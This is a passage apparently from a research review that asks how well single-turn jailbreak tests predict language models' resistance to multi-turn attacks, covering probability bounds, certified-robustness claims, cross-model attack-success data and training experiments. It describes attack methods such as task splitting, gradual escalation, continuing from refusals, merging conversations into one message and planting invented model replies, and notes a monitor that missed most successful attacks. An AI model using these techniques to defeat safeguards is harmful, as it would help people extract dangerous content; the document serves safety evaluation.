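B measures the risk the model would have had at the same histories before the training. The coverage ρ is the share of B at histories that match a training request with the same harmful intent. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful words at those requests, ε how much the risk may differ between a request and the matching history, and L any new risk that training caused elsewhere. Suppose training cuts the probability of harmful words tenfold, coverage is 90%, each of the two comparisons between request and history can be off by a factor of two, and L is zero. The limit is then 46% of B, so a tenfold improvement on single requests guarantees only that the risk in conversation falls by about half. A single-turn test can provide evidence about Δ, but estimating ρ, ε and L requires looking at conversations.

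Even a correct sum leaves out harm assembled from individually harmless replies, which *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls conversational risk accumulation. If the judge scores each reply separately, every uₜ in such a conversation is zero, so the union bound is also zero.

### The product bound

The uₜ depend on the attack, so a guarantee against every attack needs a worst case. Let s be the lowest probability of a safe reply over all permitted messages and all safe histories, which are those with no harmful reply so far. Whatever the attacker does, each turn following a safe history is safe with probability at least s, so all m turns are safe with probability at least sᵐ.

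In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast the guaranteed probability of a safe conversation falls as turns are added. With s = 0.95, it is 0.60 at ten turns, 0.36 at twenty and 0.08 at fifty. A developer who needed at least 0.90 could allow only two turns. Guaranteeing 0.90 over fifty turns would require an s of about 0.998.

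A clean single-turn test can't supply a value for s, because it limits the average success rate of sampled messages after an empty history, whereas s is the safety of the worst message after the worst safe history. Using the test's limit for s would also treat a ten-turn conversation as ten unrelated first messages. With 100 prompts, the upper limit of 2.95% on p would give s = 0.9705 and a probability of 0.74 that all ten turns are safe, which is the complement of the earlier 26% for ten attempts.

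### A certificate for conversations

Liu and colleagues aim to prove such guarantees and improve on the product bound. They represent each conversation history as a point in a numerical space with a safe region and an unsafe region. At every turn, the attacker sees the current point and picks a message from a permitted set. They define k-turn certified robustness as the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the conversation stays in the safe region for k turns.

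Their first improvement divides the safe region into clusters of similar histories, which they call modes. A conversation may be very safe while it stays within a cluster and less safe when it moves to another. In their example, each of 20 turns is safe with probability at least 0.9, which gives a product bound of 0.12. If turns within a cluster are safe with probability at least 0.98, moves are safe with probability at least 0.7, and there are at most three moves, the bound doubles to 0.24. This gain is possible in principle, but it depends on the three-move limit. An attacker who can change the subject at every turn, or steer the conversation into the weakest cluster and keep it there, can remove most of the gain.

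The second improvement uses a property called safety persistence. Each safe history has a margin, its distance from the unsafe region. A system is persistent at level β if, from every safe history and against every permitted attacker, the next turn has probability at least β of both being safe and keeping a set fraction of the margin. Liu and colleagues prove that all k turns are then safe with probability at least βᵏ. They say this improves on the product bound whenever β is greater than s, the worst-case per-turn safety.

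That condition can never hold. Every turn that is safe and keeps its margin is also a safe turn, so if the first kind has probability at least β from every safe history, the second does too. By definition, s is then at least β. So βᵏ is at most sᵏ, and the persistence bound can at best match the simple product. The theorem is true, but the advantage claimed for it doesn't exist. The same objection applies to the paper's illustration, in which β = 0.98 allows five turns and s = 0.9 only one, and to a synthetic test in which the persistence bound beat the simple one more than 21-fold at 100 turns.

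Liu and colleagues nevertheless report β as 0.79 and s as 0.78 for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They estimated β by sampling 100 pairs of history and message per cluster and counting how often the next turn was safe with enough margin left. This estimate is an average over sampled inputs, while s is meant to be a worst case, and an average will normally exceed a minimum. The claimed gain comes from the difference between typical and worst inputs, with some sampling error, and not from persistence.

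The combined formula, which uses both clusters and persistence, has a similar problem. It equals the cluster bound multiplied by β once for every move, so it can't be higher than the cluster bound alone. But the reported values for LLaMA-2 at five turns are 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for clusters alone.

The paper's tightness results are more useful. For any set of cluster and move probabilities, Liu and colleagues construct a system whose safety falls exactly as fast as the cluster bound, provided the clusters don't overlap. They also construct a system in which every turn is safe with the same probability regardless of what came before, so its safety over k turns is exactly the product of the per-turn probabilities. Someone who knows only the worst-case safety of a single turn therefore cannot prove a better bound than the product, though a particular model may well be safer than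 that bound implies.

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues computed bounds for six models and attacked them with harmful requests from a standard set. At five turns, certified safety ranged from 0.28 for Vicuna-7B to 0.55 for GPT-4o. At ten turns, it fell to 0.08 for Vicuna-7B and 0.32 for GPT-4o, and at twenty turns it was 0.02 for LLaMA-2. Observed safety was always higher than certified safety. For example, against a gradual-escalation attack, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and LLaMA-2 in 22% of twenty-turn trials.

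These results only weakly support the guarantee, because the escalation attack followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the replies. Liu and colleagues call it a weaker adversary than the original Crescendo. The worst-case probabilities in the bounds were also estimated from just 100 altered prompts per cluster, and the clusters came from ordinary safe conversations. Even with no failures in 100 samples, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe would be 0.9705 for one turn, and so at most 0.55 over twenty turns.

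The largest restriction in the formal guarantee is on what the attacker can send. The guarantee covers only messages within a small edit distance of a reference message, which in most of the experiments meant up to five inserted, deleted or substituted characters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover an attacker who reads a reply and writes a new question. Multi-turn attacks are dangerous because attackers can do this.

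### Estimating very rare replies

With ordinary sampling, a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean replies. Several groups have found ways to study rare harmful replies with fewer samples, mostly for one prompt at a time.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model to give harmful replies more readily, sample from the altered version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If half the altered model's replies are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those, the original's harmful rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It produces estimates rather than guaranteed limits, and it needs access to the model's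 weights.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a prompt gets a harmful reply. A model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its possible replies form a branching tree with a known probability on each branch. Their algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up the probabilities of those it finds, so the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply. In one test on Phi-4, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave an interval from 0 to 26%, while the search proved that the probability was at least about 2 in 100 trillion. Such a lower bound can show that a prompt can produce harm, but not that the prompt is safe.

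Wadhwa and colleagues put upper and lower bounds on the probability. Their program, BEAVER, explores the same kind of tree, starting with the most likely branches, and the gap between the bounds is the probability it hasn't yet resolved. They call a prompt safe if the model's reply is acceptable with probability at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. Of 300 prompts that invited insecure code from Qwen3-4B, the program proved 103 risky and 54 safe and left 143 undecided. Replies had at most 32 tokens, and each prompt took about two minutes. If each turn of a ten-turn conversation met the 0.9 threshold, multiplying the bounds would guarantee only a 0.35 probability that all ten replies were acceptable.

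*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead computes a high-confidence upper limit on risk for a chosen way of generating text, using a guardrail model as the judge. Like any limit that relies on a judge, this one doesn't account for harmful outputs the judge misses.

All these methods start with known prompts, but a conversation also needs a source for each later user message. Angell and colleagues propose a user simulator, a model that generates each user message from the conversation so far. They extend their formula by multiplying the weights for all the model's replies. Small mismatches between the original and altered models then multiply too, so the estimate becomes noisier as the conversation gets longer. The estimate would also be an average over simulated users, so it could be one in 10,000 even if some strategy always works but the simulator almost never uses it.

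A tree search would have to branch on the attacker's messages as well as the model's. Salmani and Lewis tried a complete search with only two versions of each message from either side. They describe eleven messages as the greatest depth at which a full search was practical, and by then each starting prompt had led to 2,048 conversations.

Testers can set statistical limits for conversations if they fix the distribution of attacks. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of a catastrophic reply over a stated distribution of query sequences. Its cybercrime results include a lower bound of more than 70% for DeepSeek-R1 under one such distribution. The zero-failure logic applies to whole conversations as it does to single prompts. If 100 randomly drawn conversations produced no harmful reply, the upper limit would again be 2.95% for conversations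 of that kind.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies the same logic to multi-step AI agents. If a tester runs nᵢ trials on segment i of a task, and that segment fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that every trial is clean is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ over all segments. The tester must choose the number of trials for each segment before seeing any results. For a conversation, some segments would have to start from long, awkward histories, and the tester would still have to choose which ones.

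Only a bound over all inputs removes that choice. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines one for a narrower purpose. A model is domain-certified if the probability that it answers outside its intended subject has an upper limit that holds even against an adversary. A conversation history is also input text, so a limit of one in a million for every possible input would hold at every turn, and by the union bound the probability of an off-subject answer over ten turns would be at most ten in a million. But staying on subject is easier to define than being harmless. The publisher's chatbot could have a perfect certificate for talking only about detective novels and still reveal the ending to every reader who keeps asking.

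## Models tested both ways and how well one result predicts the other

To learn how well a clean single-turn result predicts resistance to multi-turn attacks, researchers have to test the same models both ways and see how often those that resist single-turn attacks also resist multi-turn ones.

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that single-turn and multi-turn attacks can have very different success rates against the same model. That year, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, in which people tried to jailbreak models through conversation. The models' defences had kept automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates, but the people succeeded more than 70% of the time. Those models are now old, and studies from 2026 are a better guide to current ones.

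### Four models with no single-turn failures

*Breaking the Assumptions* mainly tested add-on defences for six open-weight models that people can run on their own computers. As a baseline, the researchers sent each model 100 jailbreak prompts with no defence in place. They wrote some of the prompts and collected the rest from more than 40 public sources. Four models refused all 100, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56.

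The researchers then ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each model, in which the attacker split a harmful goal into polite questions that each looked harmless. Among the four models with clean single-turn results, OLMo-3.1 failed in 5.0% of conversations, Gemma 4 in 21.0%, Qwen 3.6 in 34.9% and DeepSeek-r1 in 75.7%. Phi-4 failed in 56.1% and Granite in 59.9%.

The multi-turn rates for the four clean models are all above 2.95%, the upper limit on a model's single-message failure rate when it refuses all 100 test prompts. OLMo's rate is 1.7 times that limit, and DeepSeek's is 26 times.

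Four turns also give the attacker four chances. Four independent messages that each worked 2.95% of the time would succeed at least once in 11% of conversations, so extra attempts alone could explain OLMo's 5.0%, but they can't easily explain the other models' rates. To reach Gemma's 21.0% through independent attempts, each message would have to work 5.7% of the time, and a model with that failure rate has about a 0.3% chance of refusing 100 messages in a row. The chance is far smaller for Qwen and DeepSeek. Either the conversations made these three models easier to attack, or the attacks in the conversations were stronger than the single messages.

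The second possibility is hard to rule out because the two tests used different prompts. Many of the single messages were role-plays and invented scenarios that had already circulated on public forums, where developers could have found and trained against them. The conversations instead split up a task. A cleaner comparison would pursue the same goals in both tests.

Unlike the baseline test, the conversations also had a monitor that checked the exchange after every turn and could stop it. Any effect the monitor had should have lowered the failure rate, so it doesn't explain the increase. It had little effect, raising no alarm in 87.9% of the successful attacks.

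Llama Guard 3, an automated classifier, judged the responses, and three people checked a subset of its labels. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in twenty, OLMo's entire 5.0% could be false alarms. It flagged none of the 400 single replies from the four clean models, so false alarms on single replies must be rare, but it may make more mistakes on four-turn exchanges. Its error rate would still have to be very high to account for 34.9% or 75.7%.

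*Breaking the Assumptions* tested six models, four of which refused every attack in the single-turn test. Those four failed in 34% of multi-turn conversations on average, against 58% for the other two. The single-turn test therefore gave some information, and the paper's conclusion that it did not predict multi-turn outcomes for any of the six models is a little too strong. But DeepSeek, the model that failed most often in conversation, was one of the four that had refused every single-turn attack.

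### Fifteen closed models

The largest set of models tested both ways comes from Conley and Chang's study for Cisco, which covered 15 closed models from five developers. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and analysed 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attackers used role-play, misdirection, reframing of refusals, task splitting and gradual escalation.

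None of the 15 models had a clean single-turn result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came closest, failing on 44 of the 2,006 single-turn prompts (2.19%), and its multi-turn failure rate was 11.16%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 2.74% single-turn and 24.68% multi-turn, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 18.10% and 73.35%. But Amazon's three Nova models had multi-turn failure rates 26 to 35 percentage points below their single-turn rates.

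Measured rates can reverse like this when the two tests use different attacks. Here the subject matter seems to have differed too. Single prompts succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the leading categories for multi-turn attacks included murder and the exploitation of people. A model that readily writes profanity but refuses to help with murder would do badly on the single-turn test and well on the multi-turn one. This may partly explain Nova's reversal, but that is only a guess.

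Cisco's multi-turn rates are shares of attacks, not of conversations, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, 52 of 466 attacks (11.16%) succeeded, across 97 conversations. The share of conversations with at least one success would be about 11% if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, about 43% if attacks in the same conversation succeeded independently, and 54% if each success was in a different conversation. Cisco's rates therefore can't be compared directly with those in *Breaking the Assumptions*, which are shares of conversations.

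Counting attacks also makes the rates look more precise than they are. If the 466 attacks were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's 24.68% would be about 3.9 points either way. But attacks in the same conversation share a history, so they probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the study would effectively have 97 observations per model, and the margin would be 8.6 points.

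Conley and Chang reused the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them. Cisco's researchers had chosen the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the figures describe a deliberately difficult test. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. Its summary of the study argues that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" and mentions Cisco AI Defense, a product it sells for that purpose. Cisco therefore benefits when models look weak in general. It is less clear that Cisco would benefit from any particular ranking of the models, and the ranking is what matters for prediction.

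Other tests that vary attack length also find that longer attacks succeed more often. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play companion characters, using 1,300 settings per model at each of four conversation lengths. The mean share of unsafe conversations was 9.80% at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. For eight of the ten models, the share rose with each increase in length.

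*Adaptive Adversaries* used the same 21 scenarios, attackers, defending models and scoring to measure both single-message and multi-round attacks. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the attacker's first message counted, and 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds. The defending models kept no memory between rounds, so the increase came from repeated, adaptive attempts rather than conversation history. The 0–1% figure only approximates a single-turn test result, because an attacker with 15 rounds has no reason to open with the best single message.

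Such averages show that failure rates usually rise with more turns, but not whether the models that do best on single messages also do best in multi-turn conversations.

### Comparing the two rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. To calculate Spearman's version, rank the n models from lowest to highest on each test, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

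ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Conley and Chang's text supplies both rates for nine of the models, in two cases through the difference between them.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn rank | d² |
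|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 8 | 5 | 9 |
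| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The squared differences add to 72, so ρ = 1 − 432/720 = 0.40. This correlation is weak, and with only nine models it could easily be due to chance. If we drop the three Nova models and rank the remaining six again, the squared differences add to 4 and ρ rises to 0.89.

Someone who had only the single-turn scores could not have known that Nova was an exception, which is a reason not to set it aside and keep the 0.89. The nine models are also an unusual selection, because eight of them have gaps of more than 15 points between their two rates, while none of the six missing models does.

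We can largely fill in those six. Four are Claude models, and Cisco's summary puts the single-turn rates of the whole Claude family between 2.19% and 3.64%. The other two are GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. We can calculate their rates from Cisco's public leaderboard, which gives each model a combined score that averages its single-turn and multi-turn resistance. Shvartsman, in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*, lists a score of 89.1 for Mini. Mini resisted 87.82% of multi-turn attacks, so its single-turn resistance must have been about 2 × 89.1 − 87.82 = 90.4%, a failure rate of about 9.6%. Nano's score of 88.9 also gives about 9.6%. The leaderboard figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 match those in the study, so it seems safe to combine the two sources.

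The exact order of some Claude models is still unknown, but the possible orders all give a rank correlation (ρ) between 0.43 and 0.51 for the full set of 15 models, and between 0.48 and 0.64 without the Nova models. So the 0.89 depended on leaving out the six models as well as Nova. With 15 independent models, ρ has to be above about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and these 15 are not independent, since five are Claude models and four come from OpenAI.

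OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on far fewer single prompts than the smaller Mini and Nano models (2.74% against about 9.6%), but its multi-turn failure rate was about twice as high (24.68% against 12.18% and 12.61%). A customer who chose among the three by single-turn score would have picked the one most vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

A model's single-turn and multi-turn rates can move together when a setting changes. The testers ran xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. With reasoning on, its single-turn rate fell from 34.15% to 23.98% and its multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. A result for one setting of a model may therefore not hold for another.

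For the six models in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ρ is similar, at 0.44, when the four models with clean single-turn results are tied at the average of the first four ranks. Six models are too few for that number to mean much on its own. Together, the two studies suggest that single-turn scores are somewhat related to multi-turn scores but are a poor basis for ranking models.

### Models that share a clean score

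A correlation between single-turn and multi-turn results can't help you choose between models with the same single-turn score. If four models all have zero single-turn failures, they could still rank in any order on multi-turn robustness. The correlation across those four alone is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the spread of their single-turn scores, which is zero. OLMo and DeepSeek had identical single-turn results, but their multi-turn rates were 71 points apart.

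Statisticians call the more general problem restricted range. Suppose that multi-turn rates depend on single-turn rates along a straight line with slope β, plus other influences that have nothing to do with the single-turn rate. If the single-turn rates have standard deviation s, and the other influences have standard deviation e, the ordinary correlation between the two rates is

r = βs / √(β²s² + e²)

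If βs is 0.8 and e is 0.6, r is 0.8. If we then keep only the models with good single-turn scores, and s is a quarter as large among them, βs falls to 0.2 and r falls to 0.2/√0.40, or about 0.32. The underlying relationship is the same, but other influences now account for most of the differences between models. As developers get better at blocking single-turn attacks, the scores bunch together near zero, and single-turn tests become less useful for comparing leading models.

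Chance makes models with similar single-turn scores even harder to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 44 of Cisco's single prompts and GPT-5.4 on 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the multi-turn test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 52 attacks and GPT-5.4 on about 115.

A larger or harder test, or the methods for estimating very rare replies, could still reveal differences in clean models' true single-message failure rates. None of these studies shows whether those finer differences correlate with multi-turn robustness.

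### Why the two results might go together

In Cisco's data, models with low single-turn rates had a narrower range of multi-turn rates. All nine models with single-turn rates below 10% had multi-turn rates between 11% and 25%. The other six ranged from 8% to 88% in the multi-turn test, and only Nova 2 Lite was below 25%. A buyer who rejected every model with a single-turn rate above 10% would have excluded the models with the highest multi-turn rates, but also Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest.

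This pattern has at least two possible explanations. The same training may protect against both kinds of attack, since a model that has learned to recognise a harmful purpose may recognise it on the fifth turn as well as the first. Or developers who work hard on single messages may also work hard on conversations, using separate training for each. According to Cisco's summary, models with narrower gaps between their two rates tended to come from companies that publicly emphasise safety, which fits the second explanation. If the training is separate, a new developer could train for single messages but not conversations, and its clean single-turn result would then be a misleading guide to multi-turn attacks.

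Experiments that change a model's training and then test it both ways can help separate the two. Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues, whose theorem on training and multi-turn risk appears in the previous section, trained five open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 400 single-message harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply to encourage and an unsafe reply to discourage. The training included no multi-turn conversations. They then tested the models against seven multi-turn attack methods, two that replayed fixed messages and five that adapted to the model's replies. The study used any-turn scoring.

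The mean success rate of the seven attacks fell from 59.9% to 27.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.4% to 27.3% on Qwen-3.5-9B. The training examples were all single messages, so this is direct evidence that protection can carry over to multi-turn attacks.

More frequent refusals may explain some of the improvement, but they can't explain all of it. After training, Llama refused 17.23% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 5.48%. A milder version of the training lowered that figure to 12.15% and still held the multi-turn rate to 31.32%. An older training method produced almost the same rate of needless refusals, 11.75%, but left the multi-turn rate at 59.28%.

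The older methods are evidence against relying on such transfer. Fengpeng Li and colleagues applied seven of them to the same 400 requests, and five left Llama with a higher mean multi-turn rate than before training. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven raised the mean, from 47.14% to between 54.68% and 59.40%, while the new method lowered it to 34.43%. Small differences between methods deserve little weight because the results tables seem to contain copying errors. For example, the seven multi-turn rates for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama. But the contrast on Qwen-3.6-27B is large, and it suggests that the effect on conversations depends on the training method as well as the examples.

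Before the new training, the study's two single-turn attack methods succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B 7.04% and 5.75% of the time. Afterwards, neither succeeded, but multi-turn attacks still succeeded between 12.67% and 76.73% of the time, depending on the method. Multi-turn conversations had become safer along with single messages, but the single-turn results greatly understated the remaining multi-turn risk.

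*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from multi-turn to single-turn. It used successful multi-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to train the model to respond more safely, both at the final harmful step and at the earlier steps that led up to it. In single-message tests after this training, the success rate of a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks fell from 32.33% to 8.33%. The failure rate fell from 36.39% to 7.72% on a set of disguised harmful requests, and from 3.88% to zero on plain ones.

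He and colleagues also tried two earlier recipes for multi-turn safety training. MUSE-D lowered all three single-turn rates. SafeMT (a different project from the image benchmark of that name) cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 47.17% to 3.14% and that of the role-play jailbreaks to 12.67%. But it raised failures on disguised single requests from 36.39% to 41.84%, and on plain ones from 3.88% to 8.98%.

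Protection against one multi-turn attack doesn't always carry over to another either. MUSE-D reduced the success rate of its designers' own attack from 51.57% to 6.28%, but He and colleagues' attack still worked 50.94% of the time, down from 87.84%. If training against one kind of conversation leaves a model this exposed to another, training against single messages is unlikely to protect reliably against all of them.

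These experiments make it more plausible that single-turn and multi-turn failure rates share a cause, but they also show why the correlation between the two is unlikely to be stable. Two developers can reach the same single-turn score with different training methods and have very different multi-turn failure rates, and readers can't tell from the score alone which method each developer used.

### From a correlation to a forecast

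A correlation describes models already tested both ways, but someone with a clean single-turn result for a new model wants a forecast of its multi-turn rate, preferably with a margin of error.

One rough way to predict a model's multi-turn rate is to use the rate of whichever other model has the closest single-turn score. Across the nine Cisco models in the table, these predictions miss by an average of 28 points. Ignoring the single-turn scores and predicting the average multi-turn rate of the other eight models misses by an average of 24 points, so using the scores in this way makes the predictions worse.

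Single-turn rates predict multi-turn rates worst for Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The two models' single-turn rates differ by only two prompts out of 2,006, but their multi-turn rates, 7.89% and 88.30%, are the lowest and highest in the study.

A simpler rule works slightly better. We split the nine models into those with single-turn rates below 5% and the rest, then predict each model's multi-turn rate as the average of the others in its group. These predictions miss by 22 points on average, a small improvement over ignoring the single-turn rates. The improvement would probably be larger with all 15 models, because the missing six have low rates on both tests, but 15 models from five developers is still a very small sample.

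Multiplying the single-turn rate by a ratio from earlier tests is also an unreliable way to forecast the multi-turn rate. In Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, multi-turn rates were 2 to 10 times as high as single-turn rates, so a single-turn rate of 3% would give a forecast of 6% to 30%. Some of the closed models fell outside that range, since Grok with reasoning on had a ratio of 1.8 and the Nova models had ratios below 0.5. If a model has no single-turn failures, the forecast is always zero, which is wrong for the four models in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

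A usable forecast would need results from dozens of models, tested both ways with the same harmful goals, the same judge and stated attack budgets. Researchers would have to settle on the forecasting rule before testing it on models they hadn't used to build it. Some of those models should come from developers not already in the data, since a rule can appear to work merely because it fits one company's habits. The forecast should also be more accurate than a guess based on the average multi-turn rate of recent models.

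Most importantly, the sample would need many models with clean single-turn results, because those are the models people want to know about. By the zero-failure calculation, if 29 such models, drawn fairly from those that companies release, all had multi-turn attack success rates below 10%, one could say with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten clean models do, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. *Breaking the Assumptions* includes only four clean models, and three of them had multi-turn rates above 10%.

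A rule for forecasting multi-turn results from single-turn scores would also need regular checking. Once customers take a single-turn score as a sign of multi-turn safety, developers have a reason to train for that score. Some of the older methods that Fengpeng Li and colleagues tested lowered the success rate of a single-turn attack on Llama but slightly raised the multi-turn rate. If developers widely adopted training like that, a rule built on earlier models would underestimate how often multi-turn attacks succeed on their new ones.

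## What a conversation adds beyond longer prompts and more attempts

Multi-turn attacks usually succeed more often than single-turn ones, but this may simply be because a conversation gives the attacker more text and more chances to succeed. A single-turn attacker could get both by writing longer messages and sending more of them. If these advantages explained the whole gap, a bigger single-turn test would measure most of the multi-turn risk.

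A conversation also lets the attacker read each reply before writing the next message, and it puts the model's own words in the history. Researchers can measure how much these differences matter by keeping an attack's content the same and changing only its format, or by giving every attacker the same budget.

### The same content in one message or several

In *One-Shot is Enough* (published as *M2S*), Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with 537 conversations from Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) in which people had jailbroken a language model. They merged the user's messages from each conversation into one long message, leaving out the model's replies, and made three versions that differed only in layout. They sent the merged messages to four models, and also sent the same models the original messages turn by turn. A judge scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, and a score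 of at least 0.25 counted as a success.

| Model | Original conversation | Each merged version | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%, 81.4%, 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%, 87.3%, 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2%, 62.6%, 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8%, 87.5%, 88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last column, are higher than the original rates for all four models. But in that column the single-message attacker gets three tries and the conversation only one. Of the twelve individual results, six are higher than the original rates and six are lower, including all three on Llama-3-70B. The twelve average 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the conversations. So format made little difference on average, and most of the headline gain came from the extra tries.

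The merged messages were also much shorter than the conversations, averaging about 1,100 tokens against 2,700, because they lacked the model's replies. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain why the conversations worked.

The scoring method suggests that the conversations were somewhat stronger than these averages imply. The judge scored only the final turn of each conversation, whereas the single reply to a merged message could answer all the questions at once.

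The other is the low threshold for success. If we count only replies with the maximum harmfulness score, the conversations succeeded 25.2% of the time on average and the merged messages 20.3%. Ten of the twelve merged versions did worse than the original by this measure. On GPT-4o mini, the share of maximum scores fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, although the ordinary success rate barely changed.

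The merged messages also depend on conversations that had already happened. In the example of the publisher's chatbot from the first section, a reader who has learned from the alibis that only the doctor is left can put everything, including the question about the doctor, into one message and pass it to a friend. The friend needs only one turn, but the first reader could not have written that message without the earlier replies. Ha and colleagues show that one message can often deliver what an attacker found through a conversation, but not that an attacker limited to single messages would have found it.

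Some tactics also need a real exchange. Ha and colleagues report that telling the model to continue from its refusal seemed to depend on the multi-turn format, although irrelevant distracting instructions became more effective in a single message.

In an older experiment, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, 2024) disguised each harmful request with a simple code, then sent the same text both as one message and split over several. They hand-labelled the results of 382 such attacks on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%.

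That small average gap hid larger differences in both directions. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only as a conversation, so a single-turn test would have missed them, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none worked only as a conversation, so a single-turn test would have missed no successful attacks.

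These percentages probably come from very few attacks. The 382 attacks were spread across eight models, about 48 each, and the Claude figures match 5/12 and 1/12. If the counts were that small, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

Random variation in replies also makes the formats look more different than they are. Suppose every attack works half the time in either format, and each is tried once per format. Two thirds of the attacks that succeed at least once will succeed in only one format, even though the format makes no difference. To rule this out, a tester would have to repeat each attack several times in each format.

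### What a test of long messages would cover

In principle, a single-turn test that included every possible long message would cover much of the multi-turn risk. Anyone can write out the user's side of a successful conversation as one message, and on the four models that Ha and colleagues tested, such messages worked about as often as the conversations. For models like these, W₁ over all long messages might be close to Wₘ, although we know from the inclusion argument only that W₁ is no higher than Wₘ.

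Ordinary test sets consist largely of direct requests and requests in a known disguise, and contain few messages that condense a long, successful conversation. A model can refuse all 2,006 prompts in a set like Cisco's and still comply with a condensed conversation of a kind the set doesn't include.

Even a complete set of user messages would leave out the model's replies, which are also part of the conversation history. A chat product records these replies and labels them as the model's. A user can paste an invented reply into a message, but the model receives it as text from the user. Some developer interfaces let customers supply the whole history, including replies the model never gave. Most users don't have that option, so they can get a half-finished harmful answer into the history as the model's own only by persuading the model to write it.

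The merged messages left out those replies, so they provide indirect evidence of how much the replies matter. Leaving them out made little difference at the 0.25 threshold. It seems to have mattered more at the maximum score, though the change of layout could also be responsible.

### Equal budgets

Extra attempts are easier to control for than content because a tester can count them. Zhang and colleagues controlled for them in MT-JailBench, which tested five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals. They rebuilt each attack from five interchangeable parts: the overall strategy, the program that writes the messages, the method for rewording a message after a failure, the judge, and the rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop. This let them change one part or limit while keeping everything else the same.

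In the first setting, each attack ran as its designers intended, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the second, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of counting successes. The published attacks come with different judges, some much more lenient than others, so the stricter count required three judges to agree. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 were:

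| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

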